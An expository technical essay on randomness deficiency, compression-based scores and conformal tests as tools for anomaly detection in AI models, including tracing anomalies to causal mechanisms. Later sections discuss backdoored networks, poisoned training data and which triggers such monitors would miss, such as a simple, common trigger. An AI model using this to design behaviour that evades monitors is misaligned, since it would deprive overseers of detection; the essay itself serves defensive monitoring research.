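1. Every e-test compares P with a rival distribution. We multiply the payout for each object by P(x) and call the result Q(x). Since the expected payout is at most 1, the values of Q(x) add up to at most 1, so we can treat them almost as probabilities. The payout is then Q(x)/P(x), and the score is -log P(x) + log Q(x).
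2. If a program can approximate the payout from below and can compute P, it can also approximate Q(x) from below.
3. Any Q of this kind yields a prefix-free code. As the program runs, its estimate of Q(x) rises. Each time the estimate passes a new power of 1/2, say 2^-k, we reserve a codeword of k+1 bits for x. The weights of the codewords reserved for x total at most Q(x), so all the weights together total at most 1, which leaves enough room for every codeword. The shortest codeword for x has at most two bits more than -log Q(x).

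A program can contain the instructions for this code, so K(x given P) is at most -log Q(x) + c, where c is roughly the length of the shortest program for the rival test. The deficiency is therefore at least -log P(x) + log Q(x) - c.

Randomness deficiency can give an anomaly a much higher score than a particular e-test does. For a bell curve, the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean has an average of 1, so it is a valid payout. A reading ten standard deviations out gives a payout of 100, which is a score of less than 7 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues derive a bound that implies a deficiency of at least about 65 bits for the same reading, apart from a constant.

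### Three hard cases

A reading at the mean of a bell curve has the highest probability density, so no test for extreme values would flag it. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the instrument records nine decimal places, so that the exact mean has a probability of about 2^-31. A program that can read P needs only the instruction "output the mean", and if that takes ten bits, the deficiency is 31 − 10 = 21 bits. A nearby reading such as 0.482719365 is slightly less probable but has no short description, so its deficiency is about zero.

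Each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits to the score of the exact mean, so the score depends on how precisely we record the data. It also depends on whether P is correct about such special values. Many neural networks contain units that output exactly zero much of the time. For those units, P should give zero a high probability, and a zero should then score nothing.

Stuck sensors are easier to catch. Suppose 50 sensors give independent readings, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the ordinary idle value. The probability that all 50 show it is about 2^-498. A program that prints these readings needs 10 bits for the value and perhaps another 10 for the instruction to repeat it, so the deficiency is about 478. No single reading is unusual, but the full set has a far shorter description than P predicts. If the sensors all measured the same temperature, P would have to give agreement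 a higher probability, and the score would be much lower.

Randomness deficiency can flag data that compress worse than usual, as many practical detectors do, as well as data that compress too well. In the third case, the anomalous run with 200 active units takes 727 bits to describe, while a normal run with 100 takes about 474. The anomalous run compresses worse than usual, but its description is still shorter than the 786 bits that the code for P needs. As Ebtekar and colleagues explain, the unusual run raises the first term of the deficiency by more than it raises the second.

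Compressed length by itself can also miss an anomaly completely. *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* gives the example of a switch from a source that produces ones with probability 1/3 to one that produces them with probability 2/3. The best codes for the two sources have the same average length, so the compressed size doesn't change. But 300 bits from the second source, with 200 ones, take 375 bits in the code for the first source and only about 279 in the two-part description, which gives a score of 96.

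### Replacing the shortest program with a compressor

K is not computable, but the false-alarm limit doesn't require the shortest program. The proof requires only that the description lengths come from a prefix-free code. If L(x) is the length of x after any lossless, prefix-free compression, then -log P(x) - L(x) is also an e-test. A normal object still scores m or more with probability at most 2^-m, if P is right.

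The compressor's score is a weaker test than randomness deficiency. The decompressor and the compressed file together form a program that outputs x, so K(x given P) is at most the compressed length L(x) plus the length of the decompressor. The score can therefore exceed the deficiency by at most that fixed length, but it may be far lower than the deficiency. For example, an ordinary file compressor will not shorten the binary digits of 8.5π, although a short program can print them.

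The compressed length must include everything the decompressor needs. An ordinary compressed file isn't prefix-free, because the file system records where it ends. A 20-bit header that gives the length solves this for files of up to a million bits. Keeping the shortest result from eight compressors adds another three bits, the same kind of correction as for Shen's file compressors. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton, who developed the atypicality method, insist on this strict accounting even though nobody will ever decode the data. Without it, they write, it is "far too easy" to find a short code for a sequence.

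Ebtekar and colleagues tested a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which shortens data by finding repeated sequences, on a chain of four variables, each equal to the previous one plus random noise with ten decimal digits. In each trial, they chose one variable and set all but one digit of its noise to zero, so nearly all the variable's digits matched those of the one before it. The compressor identified the altered variable in all 100 trials. The researchers chose an anomaly that Lempel-Ziv can recognise, and they expect harder cases to need compressors "closer to general AI".

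### Detecting foreign images

Researchers in data mining and machine learning had already used scores of this form. *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* defines a sequence as atypical if it takes fewer bits to encode "in itself" than with the best code for typical data. In practice, a general-purpose compressor does the encoding. Høst-Madsen and colleagues argue that, ideally, this definition allows no false alarms, because a sequence is either atypical or not. A casino would want to investigate a long winning streak whether it came from fraud or luck. Someone who monitors a model might disagree, because investigating a sequence that is atypical by chance takes time and reveals nothing about the model.

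A better-known application began with an unexpected result from generative models, which learn a probability distribution from examples. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà and colleagues examined a generative model called Glow that was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection than to images like those it was trained on, though one would expect it to give low probabilities to images unlike its training data.

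They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. With -log P(x) as the score, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.083, so the detector ranked the normal image as more anomalous in about 92% of pairs.

Serrà and colleagues suspected that the model gave simple images higher probabilities. They took images of random noise and made them blockier until each was a single colour, and the model's probabilities for them rose at every step. Across all their datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-probability was -0.9 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. They then subtracted the compressed size from -log P(x), which gives the compressor version of randomness deficiency. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950 with FLIF, a modern image compressor,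 but only to 0.787 with the older PNG format.

For CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other objects, the corrected score reached an AUROC of 0.736 with Glow and 0.535, barely better than guessing, with another model, PixelCNN++. AUROC also measures only how well a score ranks images, not how many foreign images would score above 20 or 40 bits, where the limit on false alarms becomes useful.

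Earlier in 2019, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues) proposed a different solution. Normal images needn't lie where the model's density is highest, so the test checks whether the densities of new images are close to those of normal ones, and flags values that are too high as well as too low.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) also found the bias towards simple images in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and reported competitive results with a corrected score. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found the same bias in rectified flow models, which are a related type.

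The correction has proved unreliable. Kim and Yoon (2026) tested it on the model ResFlow in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.794. But when the model had learned handwritten digits and the foreign images showed clothing, it lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.341. The clothing was more complex than the digits, so the model already tended to give it lower probabilities without the correction. The correction probably failed because an ordinary compressor comes much less close to the shortest description for clothing than for digits. Subtracting its overlong estimate would then remove most of the evidence that the clothing is foreign.

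Kim and Yoon instead add noise to each image before scoring it, using more noise for images that are less similar to the training data, as measured with a separate, pretrained network. This raised the AUROC for house numbers to 0.992, but the similarity measure without the generative model reached 0.995.

By late 2026, the best detectors of this kind relied on other signals. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared methods on 12 pairs of image collections. With diffusion models, the compression-corrected score had an average AUROC of 0.576, slightly worse than the 0.584 for uncorrected probabilities. The paper's own method averaged 0.897. It combines the model's error in reconstructing a noisy image with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the input. The second signal comes from inside the network, as in mechanistic anomaly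 detection, but *DUO* uses it to find unusual inputs. The combined score is not a difference between two code lengths, so the 2^-m limit on false alarms does not apply to it.

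## Choosing the distribution that counts as normal

We can interpret a score of 59 bits only if we know which distribution P it is relative to. For coin tosses, the obvious P is a fair coin. For a trained model, there are at least three candidates: the network's random initial weights, the networks that the same training recipe would produce from other random seeds, and the network's activations on trusted inputs.

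### Random weights, retrained networks and trusted runs

One choice of P is the distribution from which a network's weights are drawn before training, often a bell curve. This P is easy to write down and sample from, but every well-trained network is extremely atypical under it.

A network that reads handwritten digits can have ten output units, one per digit. Before training, the weights of all ten units come from the same distribution, so the 10! = 3,628,800 ways of ordering the units are equally likely. If a network is right 95% of the time and all digits are equally common, any other ordering of its output units lowers its accuracy to 85% or less. At most one ordering can therefore reach 95%, and a random network does so with probability at most 1 in 3.6 million. This bound puts the trained network at level 21, without considering how likely random weights are to tell digits apart at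 all.

The weights themselves can give much higher scores. If training widened the spread of a billion weights by 1%, comparing the old bell curve with the wider one would typically give a score of about 140,000 bits, even if the network had learned nothing useful.

*Randomness* explains such scores with an argument from Laplace. If we find letters on a table that spell "Constantinople", we conclude that somebody arranged them, because a cause is far more probable than chance. In the formal version, a string of n bits that has a program of l bits is about 2^(n-l) times as likely to come from a randomly chosen program as from coin tosses. For trained weights, this argument correctly shows that something other than chance produced them, but we already knew that somebody had trained the network. ARC makes a similar comparison, but when a network is many standard deviations from an estimate that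 works for random networks, ARC takes this as a sign of structure that needs explaining, not as an alarm.

If P is instead the distribution of networks that the training recipe produces over random seeds, success is normal, and a network that somebody altered after training might stand out. But each sample from this P requires a whole training run. Anything the recipe reliably produces also counts as normal. If an attacker has poisoned the training data, nearly every seed may produce a network with the same backdoor, so the backdoor would not stand out.

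To get a useful test, we would also have to smooth P or compare only certain features of the networks. Suppose that training is deterministic apart from a 64-bit seed. The recipe can then produce at most 2^64 networks, each with a probability of at least 2^-64, so none of them can have a randomness deficiency above 64 bits. Any other network has probability 0 and an infinite deficiency, even if it differs from one of these only in the last digit of one weight.

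The distribution of activations on trusted inputs is the most practical choice for P, and the closest to ARC's original problem. But we know this distribution only through samples, and the definition of randomness deficiency uses the value of P(x).

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose we know that the same coin was tossed every time, but not whether it was fair. For such cases, Bienvenu and colleagues use a class test, which must stay within the limit on false alarms for every distribution in a class, here one for each possible bias. They prove that the best class test gives a sequence the lowest of its scores under the individual biases, up to a constant. The test therefore flags a sequence only if it is atypical for every bias.

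Rosencrantz's 85 heads now score zero, because a coin with two heads would always produce them. A strict alternation of heads and tails still scores highly, because it has a very short description and no coin bias gives it a probability much above 2^-85.

The same thing happens in the layer of 1,000 units. When each unit fired with probability 0.1, a run with 200 active units scored 59 bits. If we don't know the firing rate, we also have to consider a rate of 0.2, for which the code takes 722 bits. The two-part description takes 727, so there is nothing to flag. For a string of n bits with k ones, Bienvenu and colleagues give the main term of the score as

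log C(n,k) - K(x given n and k),

where C(n,k) is the number of such strings. If the 200 active units are the first 200 in the layer, this is 717 bits minus the few needed to say so. The class test has lost the anomaly in the firing rate but kept the one in the arrangement.

Widening the class further makes the test miss more anomalies. The class of all distributions includes, for each object, one that always produces that object, so a test for this class can never flag anything.

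### Tests that read P

A uniform test takes both the object and the distribution P as inputs, and its expected value under P is at most 1 for every P. Bienvenu and colleagues show that a universal uniform test exists. It would suit a monitor, because the monitor could keep using the same test after each model update and change only P.

P, the distribution that counts as normal, can contain information about the object being tested. Bienvenu and colleagues start with a patternless sequence of fair coin tosses. Wherever the sequence has a 1, they slightly raise the probability of a 1 at that position, by amounts that shrink so fast that the new distribution is almost the same as the old one. A test that can't read P still accepts the sequence as random. A uniform test can read P, so it recovers the sequence from the probabilities and flags it.

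A fitted P might cause the same problem in practice. Suppose P is a large generative model that has stored a trusted run but doesn't give it a correspondingly high probability. That run is then easy to describe given P, so it gets a high deficiency even though nothing odd happened in it. We can avoid this by scoring only runs that weren't used to fit P.

At the other extreme, Bienvenu and colleagues prove that there is a "neutral" distribution under which no sequence scores above 0. So the theory allows a P for which nothing is an anomaly, though no program can compute that P.

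### Ranking a new run among trusted runs

Martin-Löf's test for a coin of unknown bias requires that, for each number of heads k, at most a fraction 2^-m of the strings of n tosses with k heads reach level m. This makes it a test of exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the same observations is equally likely.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If we draw numbered balls from an urn without putting them back, the draws are exchangeable but not independent. Vovk (2025) explains in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* that, for infinite sequences, assuming exchangeability is equivalent to assuming independent draws from one unknown distribution. For finite sequences, the two assumptions can differ greatly. A shuffled list of the numbers 1 to N is exchangeable, but N independent draws from a single distribution produce such a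 list with probability at most N!/N^N, which is below 1% for N = 7 and about one in six million for N = 18. For 1,000 coin tosses, by contrast, a bound that Vovk (2020) proves in *Testing randomness* limits the difference to about 6 bits.

Conformal tests assume only exchangeability, so they don't need P. We choose any numerical measure of strangeness and apply it to the trusted runs and the new run. The new run's conformal p-value is the fraction of all these runs, including itself, that are at least as strange as it is. If four of 999 trusted runs are at least as strange as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000.

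A normal run is equally likely to have any rank, so it gets a p-value of 0.005 or less at most 0.5% of the time. This holds for any P and any measure of strangeness, as long as we use separate runs to fit the measure. A bad measure makes the test miss anomalies but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

Conformal p-values also contain no unknown constants. Kolmogorov guessed that the constants in his theory would be hundreds of bits for natural programming languages, not tens of thousands. But even a constant of 100 bits changes a p-value by a factor of 2^100, as Vovk (2025) points out in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*.

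### A billion runs for 30 bits

With n trusted runs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n+1), which a new run gets if it is stranger than all of them. A thousand trusted runs can provide at most about 10 bits of evidence, and a million about 20. Reaching 30 bits takes about 1.07 billion runs, and 40 bits about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand runs per second, collecting them would take 12 days for 30 bits and 35 years for 40, and we would need grounds for trusting them all. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) calls this a limitation "or perhaps strength", because a method that assumes so little shouldn't yield very confident conclusions.

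Assuming independence helps only slightly. Vovk (2025) shows in *Inductive randomness predictors* that this assumption lowers the minimum to 1/(e(n+1)), where e is about 2.72. The gain is 1.4 bits, so reaching 30 bits would still take about 400 million runs.

The shuffled list doesn't contradict this, even though independence gives it a p-value far smaller than 1/(n+1), because nearly all the evidence against independence comes from the trusted runs. Suppose 17 trusted runs have produced 17 different numbers between 1 and 18. Independent draws would do that with probability at most about 3 in a million, and an 18th run that supplies the missing number only multiplies this by 1/18.

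Evidence can also build up over several new runs. In *Testing randomness*, each new observation joins the comparison set after it is tested. If we break ties at random, the p-values are independent, so a gambler can bet on them as in an e-test. If we start with 999 trusted runs, the chance that each of the next three runs is stranger than everything before it is about one in a billion. This method could expose a recurring fault, but not one that does its damage in a single run. If we instead compare all the new runs with one fixed trusted set, their p-values depend on one another, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out.

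### Bad trusted sets

The guarantee fails if the trusted and new runs are not exchangeable. Leibniz raised the basic objection in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, arguing that probabilities change because their causes do. If a company collected its trusted inputs last year and its users now ask about other things, a test may flag a large share of harmless runs. Even standard datasets can fail to be exchangeable. Vovk tested a well-known collection of handwritten digits for exchangeability in its original order and got p-values of 2.7 × 10^-11 and 7.5 × 10^-16, depending on how he measured the distance between images.

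The trusted set may also contain unnoticed anomalies. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that these usually make a test too cautious. Suppose ten of 999 trusted runs come from a hidden backdoor and are the strangest in the set. A new backdoor run that is slightly less strange than those ten gets a p-value of 11/1,000, or 6.5 bits, instead of 10 bits.

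False alarms increase if the trusted set contains hidden anomalies that look less strange than normal runs. If these anomalies make up a tenth of the set, a test that flags the strangest 1% of the set will flag about 1.1% of normal runs.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all runs, not for each type of run. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% overall could have a rate of 20% on runs in a rare language. Ebtekar and colleagues want to score each mechanism given its own inputs, and they note that the available guarantees for particular conditions are too weak for this.

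### Fitting a distribution

We can get 30 bits from a few thousand runs if we model P. Suppose P is bell-shaped. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a run lies from the mean in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between the variables. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the deficiency is at least about 0.72 times the square of this distance, minus a smaller logarithmic term. At a distance of 7, the main term is about 35 bits.

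These scores depend on a part of the distribution that nobody has observed. For a single bell-shaped quantity, level 30 starts 6.1 standard deviations from the mean. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 times our estimate, normal runs will reach level 30 about 28 times as often as they should. At level 10, the same error multiplies false alarms by less than 3. If our estimate is instead 10% too high, the threshold moves out to 6.7 true standard deviations, and we miss anomalies between 6.1 and 6.7.

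The shape of P may also be wrong. Suppose one normal run in 10,000 contains a harmless kind of input that the fitted distribution gives almost no probability. Raising the threshold from level 20 to level 40 may not remove the false alarms these inputs cause, and a few thousand trusted runs may not include any such input, so we may not discover the problem from them.

We can correct for errors in the fitted distribution if we know how large they can be, but nobody knows this for the activations of a real network. If the true distribution never gives an object more than c times its fitted probability, the expected value of an e-test is at most c instead of 1, so subtracting log c from every score restores the limit on false alarms. For 1,000 independent units, an error of up to 1% in each unit's probabilities could make c as large as 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and the correction would lower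 every score by about 14 bits.

### Complex but not sophisticated

Any object x is typical of the distribution that always produces it, so finding a distribution that x is typical of is informative only if we also ask how simple that distribution can be. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest description of a set or distribution that x is typical of. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) traces the name to Koppel and Atlan, who generalised an earlier idea of Kolmogorov's.

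With sets, the definition works like the two-part description of the layer. We first describe a set S that contains x, then give the position of x in S, which takes about log |S| bits. We choose the set with the shortest description among those for which the total length of the two parts is within a preset allowance of K(x).

A million zeros have low complexity and low sophistication. A million fair coin tosses have high complexity but also low sophistication, because they are typical of a set with a short description, "all strings of a million bits". In the 727-bit description of a patternless run with 200 active units, only about 10 bits describe the set of runs with that many active units, and the other 717 pick out the particular run.

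Some objects have no such simple set. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* examines strings of maximal sophistication, in which all the information is meaningful and none is random. Finding a distribution that makes such a string typical would take about as much work as describing the string itself.

### AlphaZero's short program

In its 2026 essay, ARC suggests that a trained model's weights, which are very unusual for random numbers, might be typical of some other distribution. The description of that distribution would then be the model's structure. ARC hopes this would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one, since its methods for estimating a network's behaviour work best on typical networks.

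The essay's example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, with no training set. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, can reproduce all its weights. AlphaZero is therefore a typical output of a very simple program, so its sophistication is very low by the definition above, even though it plays at a superhuman level.

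This happens because the definition ignores running time. The short program specifies everything AlphaZero knows about Go, but we would have to repeat the training to find any of it out. ARC suggests adding a longer program that takes less time to run, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. The last program would presumably just print the weights. The programs in between might describe what the network has learned without repeating how it learned it, but ARC gives no example of one.

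*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that the most direct way of adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication gives every string the same sophistication, up to a constant. The definition requires the part of the description that represents structure to be a program that always stops. A general-purpose interpreter may run forever, but with a timeout it always stops, so it can serve as the structure of every string, and all the information specific to the string then counts as data. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, which applies to distributions instead of single strings.

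ARC does not propose using these descriptions as P for anomaly detection, and doing so would be difficult because a good description of a backdoored model's structure will include the backdoor. The model will then be typical under the resulting distribution, and somebody would still have to read the description and recognise the backdoor. ARC admits that these ideas are half-baked. It says that good toy examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

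## Tracing an anomaly to one mechanism

We can't tell from a high score alone which part of a system to inspect. If four machines on a production line make a component that scores 60 bits, the engineers need to know which machine to stop. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the score for the whole line is the sum of the machines' individual scores, up to a constant.

The analysis uses a causal network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and no loops. Each variable's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its direct causes. The probability of the whole state is the product of these conditional probabilities. If X and Y are the only variables and X affects Y, then P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x).

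Write δ for randomness deficiency. The score of the mechanism that turns x into y is

δ(y given x) = -log P(y given x) - K(y given x and the mechanism).

Here the code for y is the mechanism's own, and the program can read both x and a description of the mechanism. The theorem for n variables is

δ(x₁, …, xₙ) = δ(x₁ given its causes) + … + δ(xₙ given its causes), up to a constant.

If the four machines score 1, 57, 0 and 2 bits, nearly all of the 60 bits come from the second machine. The normal machines can't cancel its score, because a deficiency never falls far below zero. The code for P is itself one way to describe the object, so the shortest program can't be much longer than that code. Scores from a real compressor can fall well below zero, so adding them could hide an anomaly.

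### What the theorem assumes

The distributions must be computable, and the diagram must show the true causes, including any common cause of two of its variables. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019), which developed a p-value version of the same idea, also takes the diagram as given, though finding it is hard. A high score for one mechanism may therefore mean that the mechanism failed or that the diagram is wrong.

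The theorem also needs independence of mechanisms, the assumption that the mechanisms carry no information about one another or about their inputs. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, treat this as a first principle. They imagine a source that produces x and a machine that turns x into y. If the designs of the source and the machine share a lot of information, the signal x passing between them can't explain it, so something else must connect the designs, such as an engineer who worked on both.

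Two objects share information, in this sense, if the shortest program for one lets us describe the other in fewer bits. Even identical objects can share little information. If two people write down the same 1,000 bits, we suspect that they communicated, unless the bits are the binary digits of π. Those digits take few bits to describe, so knowing one copy saves few bits in describing the other.

For an example of mechanisms that do share information, suppose a machine has two settings and cuts rods of about 10 cm on one and 12 cm on the other. How often the operator uses each setting has nothing to do with the two lengths. If we wrongly treat length as the cause, we need a source that produces lengths in two clusters and a mechanism that picks the setting from the length, switching at 11 cm. The switching point has to lie between the clusters, so the supposed source and mechanism share information.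 Janzing and Schölkopf use a case of this form to argue that one can sometimes reject a causal direction for this reason alone.

### The proof for two variables

P is the full description of the system, which consists of the source P(x) and the mechanism P(y given x). All equations for K hold up to a constant.

1. Probabilities multiply, so code lengths add: -log P(x, y) = -log P(x) - log P(y given x).
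2. Shortest descriptions add too: K(x, y given P) = K(x given P) + K(y given x and P).
3. By independence, the mechanism is no help in describing x once we know the source. So K(x given P) = K(x given the source).
4. Likewise, the source is no help in describing y once we know x and the mechanism. So K(y given x and P) = K(y given x and the mechanism).

Subtracting the description lengths from the code lengths leaves δ(x) + δ(y given x). We repeat the argument for more variables, treating all the earlier variables as one combined cause of the next variable.

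*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that the rule used in step 2 is exact, up to a constant, only if the program for y is given K(x) as well as x. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give it the shortest program for x, from which it can compute both. If it is given x alone, the error grows with the logarithm of the length of x, which is roughly 20 bits for a record of a million bits. The constants may also grow with the number of variables. Janzing and Schölkopf treat that number as fixed, which is reasonable for four machines but less so if every unit of a large network is a separate variable.

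The proof also tells us what happens when independence fails. Steps 3 and 4 each discard some information that might have shortened a description. If we keep track of the savings, the joint score becomes

δ(x) + δ(y given x) + (bits the mechanism saves in describing x) + (bits the source saves in describing y, once we know x and the mechanism).

Extra information can lengthen a shortest description by at most a constant, so neither saving can be much below zero. The joint score therefore can't fall far below the sum of the separate scores, but it may exceed that sum, and the excess doesn't belong to any one mechanism.

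### An input that matches a secret

Ebtekar and colleagues give a counterexample in which the excess is as large as possible. The input x is a string of d fair coin tosses. The mechanism contains a secret d-bit string s with no pattern, and outputs the exclusive-or of x and s, which has a 0 wherever their bits agree and a 1 wherever they differ.

Suppose that x happens to equal s, so that the output is all zeros. If d is 100, the scores are:

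- The input scores about zero, because s is a patternless string and patternless strings are what the source normally produces.
- The mechanism scores about zero, because it produced exactly the output that it always produces for this input.
- The pair scores nearly 100 bits. Its probability is 2^-100, but a program that can read the mechanism only needs the instruction "output the secret string, then a row of zeros".

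The anomaly is the match between the input and the mechanism. Inspecting the source and the mechanism separately would reveal nothing wrong with either, even though the match had a probability of 2^-100. If the machine were a lock that opened on a row of zeros, we would conclude that whoever chose the input knew the combination.

### Weak causes and strong effects

If the mechanisms are independent and only one is anomalous, the joint score equals that mechanism's score. No single variable's score can then exceed it by more than a constant, because any test that uses only one variable is also a test of the whole state. Ebtekar and colleagues summarise this as "weak outliers cannot cause strong ones".

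The result extends an older principle, the conservation of randomness, which *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) develops in a general form. Under this principle, processing an object can't make it much more atypical. If a program turns x into h(x), any test of h(x) gives us a test of x, since we can run the program on x and test the result. So the deficiency of h(x), relative to the distribution of outputs, is at most that of x plus a constant. If the processing is random, *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* shows that the deficiency rises by m bits more than a constant with probability below 2^-m.

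Levin proves a matching rule that neither computation nor independent randomness can increase the information two objects share.

The constant in the conservation rule depends on the program's length. In the exclusive-or example, the program contains the d bits of the secret, so the rule allows the deficiency to rise by about d bits. It does rise by that much, from zero for the input to d for the row of zeros. For a neural network with billions of weights, the constant could be billions of bits, which would make the rule useless. Ebtekar and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the mechanism to be independent of its input instead of requiring it to be simple.

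A weaker version of the rule holds for p-values. A continuous cause scores at least 10 bits with probability 2^-10, and its effect scores at least 30 bits with probability at most 2^-30. So when the cause scores at least 10 bits, the effect scores at least 30 bits with probability at most 2^-30 / 2^-10 = 2^-20, or about one in a million. This bound holds only for causes that arise at random, because someone who chooses the cause deliberately can look for the rare values that have extreme effects.

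*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses this rule to test the diagram itself. If a proposed diagram has an unremarkable variable causing an extreme one, and the mechanism between them was supposedly working, the diagram is probably wrong. The tests limit false rejections and can work with a single anomalous event, but they assume that nobody picked the event for being anomalous and then reused it as evidence. A monitor that investigates its own alarms would tend to violate this assumption.

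### The bell-curve case

For bell-shaped distributions, we can avoid both K and its constants. Suppose each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the squared Mahalanobis distance of the whole state then equals the sum of the squared noise terms, where each term is divided by its standard deviation before squaring. Multiplying the squares by 0.72, as before, gives the main term of the deficiency in bits.

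One of their examples has three variables:

- X₁ is noise.
- X₂ = 2X₁ + noise.
- X₃ = X₁ - X₂ + noise.

All the noise terms have variance 1. Suppose that something adds 10 to X₂ while the ordinary noise terms are all zero, so the state is (0, 10, -10). X₂ normally has a variance of 5 and X₃ a variance of 3. (The paper prints 3 and 2, but 5 and 3 follow from its equations, and the conclusion is the same.)

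| What we score | Squared distance | Main term in bits |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ alone | 20 | 14 |
| X₃ alone | 33 | 24 |
| X₂ given X₁ | 100 | 72 |
| All three together | 100 | 72 |

The fault is in X₂, but an engineer who looked for the strangest reading would blame X₃. The reading of X₂ is only moderately large, but it is anomalous because X₂ normally follows X₁, and X₁ is zero. Only the score of X₂ given X₁ measures this mismatch.

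The split depends on having the causal arrows the right way round. For X₁ and X₂ alone, the total is 100. In the causal order, X₁ contributes 0 and X₂ given X₁ contributes 100. If we score X₂ first, it contributes 20, and X₁ given X₂ contributes the other 80, because an X₂ of 10 would lead us to expect an X₁ of 4. The total is still 100, but most of it is now assigned to X₁, which was working normally. A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, as several detectors for language models do, could therefore always divide its score among layers or units, but the parts would be meaningful only if it divided the score in a causal order.

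### Four variables and a compressor

Ebtekar and colleagues call their contribution "purely conceptual". Their only experiment is the Lempel-Ziv test, in which the compressor identified the altered variable in a chain of four variables in all 100 runs.

The noise has ten decimal digits and all its values are equally likely, so the code for each mechanism takes 10 × log₂ 10 ≈ 33 bits, and only the description length varies. To estimate K(xⱼ given xⱼ₋₁), the researchers compressed the two values together, compressed xⱼ₋₁ by itself, and subtracted the second length from the first. A faulty variable has nearly the same digits as the one before it, so it adds almost nothing to the compressed length, and its mechanism scores close to 33 bits. Neither value looks odd in isolation, so a detector that checked each variable separately would miss the fault.

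The researchers picked the variable with the smallest added length as the faulty one. Guessing would have been right in about 25 of the 100 runs. Their success confirms the theorem's arithmetic in a case where they knew the diagram, the noise distribution and the kind of fault. Every run also contained exactly one fault, so the compressor only ranked four candidates. The experiment didn't test whether it could detect that a fault was present, which is the main task of an anomaly detector.

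### Layers of a trained network

How the theorem applies inside a trained network is inferred here, not taken from a published result. The obvious approach is to treat each layer as a mechanism that produces its activations from the previous layer's activations.

Independence of mechanisms is doubtful here because training adjusts all the layers together. In Janzing and Schölkopf's terms, the same engineer designed every machine. But they allow us to set aside a known common origin. To find out whether two people are related, for instance, we would count only what their genomes share beyond what all human genomes have in common. We could similarly treat the training data as background and look for what the layers share beyond it.

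The layers would still share a lot of information. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. Their order is arbitrary, but the next layer has to use the same order, or it will read the wrong units. If only one of the 1000! possible orders gives a working network, a program that knows the first layer's weights and can test the network could find that order by trial and error. This would shorten the description of the second layer by about 8,530 bits.

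This does less damage than one might expect, because the proof uses only the two savings in steps 3 and 4, and one of them vanishes for a deterministic layer. Once we know the input and the weights, the output follows with probability 1 and takes almost no bits to describe. The source can't save anything further. For the same reason, the layer's own score is about zero, however strange its activations look. Adding up the scores for a whole network leaves

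δ(input) + (bits the weights save in describing the input).

Under the theorem, therefore, a layer that computes what its weights specify is never the source of an anomaly. If a hardware fault flipped a bit in the seventh layer, that layer's output would have probability 0 given its input, and the layer would get an infinite score. But in a model with a backdoor, every layer computes what its weights specify on every run, so the anomaly must lie in the input or in the relation between the input and the weights.

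We could create nonzero scores for the layers by leaving information out. For example, we could predict each layer's activations from a short summary of the previous layer and treat the errors as noise. But the errors at different layers would all depend on the same omitted details of the input. The diagram would then omit a common cause of the errors, so the theorem would no longer apply.

The second term matters most for mechanistic anomaly detection because it can be large for an input that looks entirely normal. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose that, under P, the last binary digit of each number is as random as a coin toss. An attacker replaces all 3,072 of these digits with ones calculated from a classifier's weights and the rest of the image to push the classifier towards the wrong answer. The new image is exactly as probable under P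 as the old one, and its last digits should look patternless to anyone without the weights. A program given the weights can recalculate all these digits, so the score is about 3,072 bits minus the length of that program.

A backdoor can work in the same way. Suppose the trigger is a patternless 100-bit string that training has stored in the weights. An input that contains the trigger, like the input that equals the secret string, is typical of the data but not typical given the weights. Its score could be close to 100 bits if a short program can recover the trigger from the weights.

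False alarms stay rare as long as P is right, because Levin's rule implies that a fresh input, drawn without reference to the weights, is very unlikely to share much information with them. As with runs used to fit P, we should leave out training examples, since the network may have memorised them. A famous poem pasted into a language model could also cause a false alarm if P gives well-known poems too little probability.

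The score would miss a backdoor with a simple and common trigger. If the model misbehaves whenever the input mentions a particular year, and one trusted input in 50 mentions it, the mention can add at most about log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits to the score, however unusual the mechanism behind the output.

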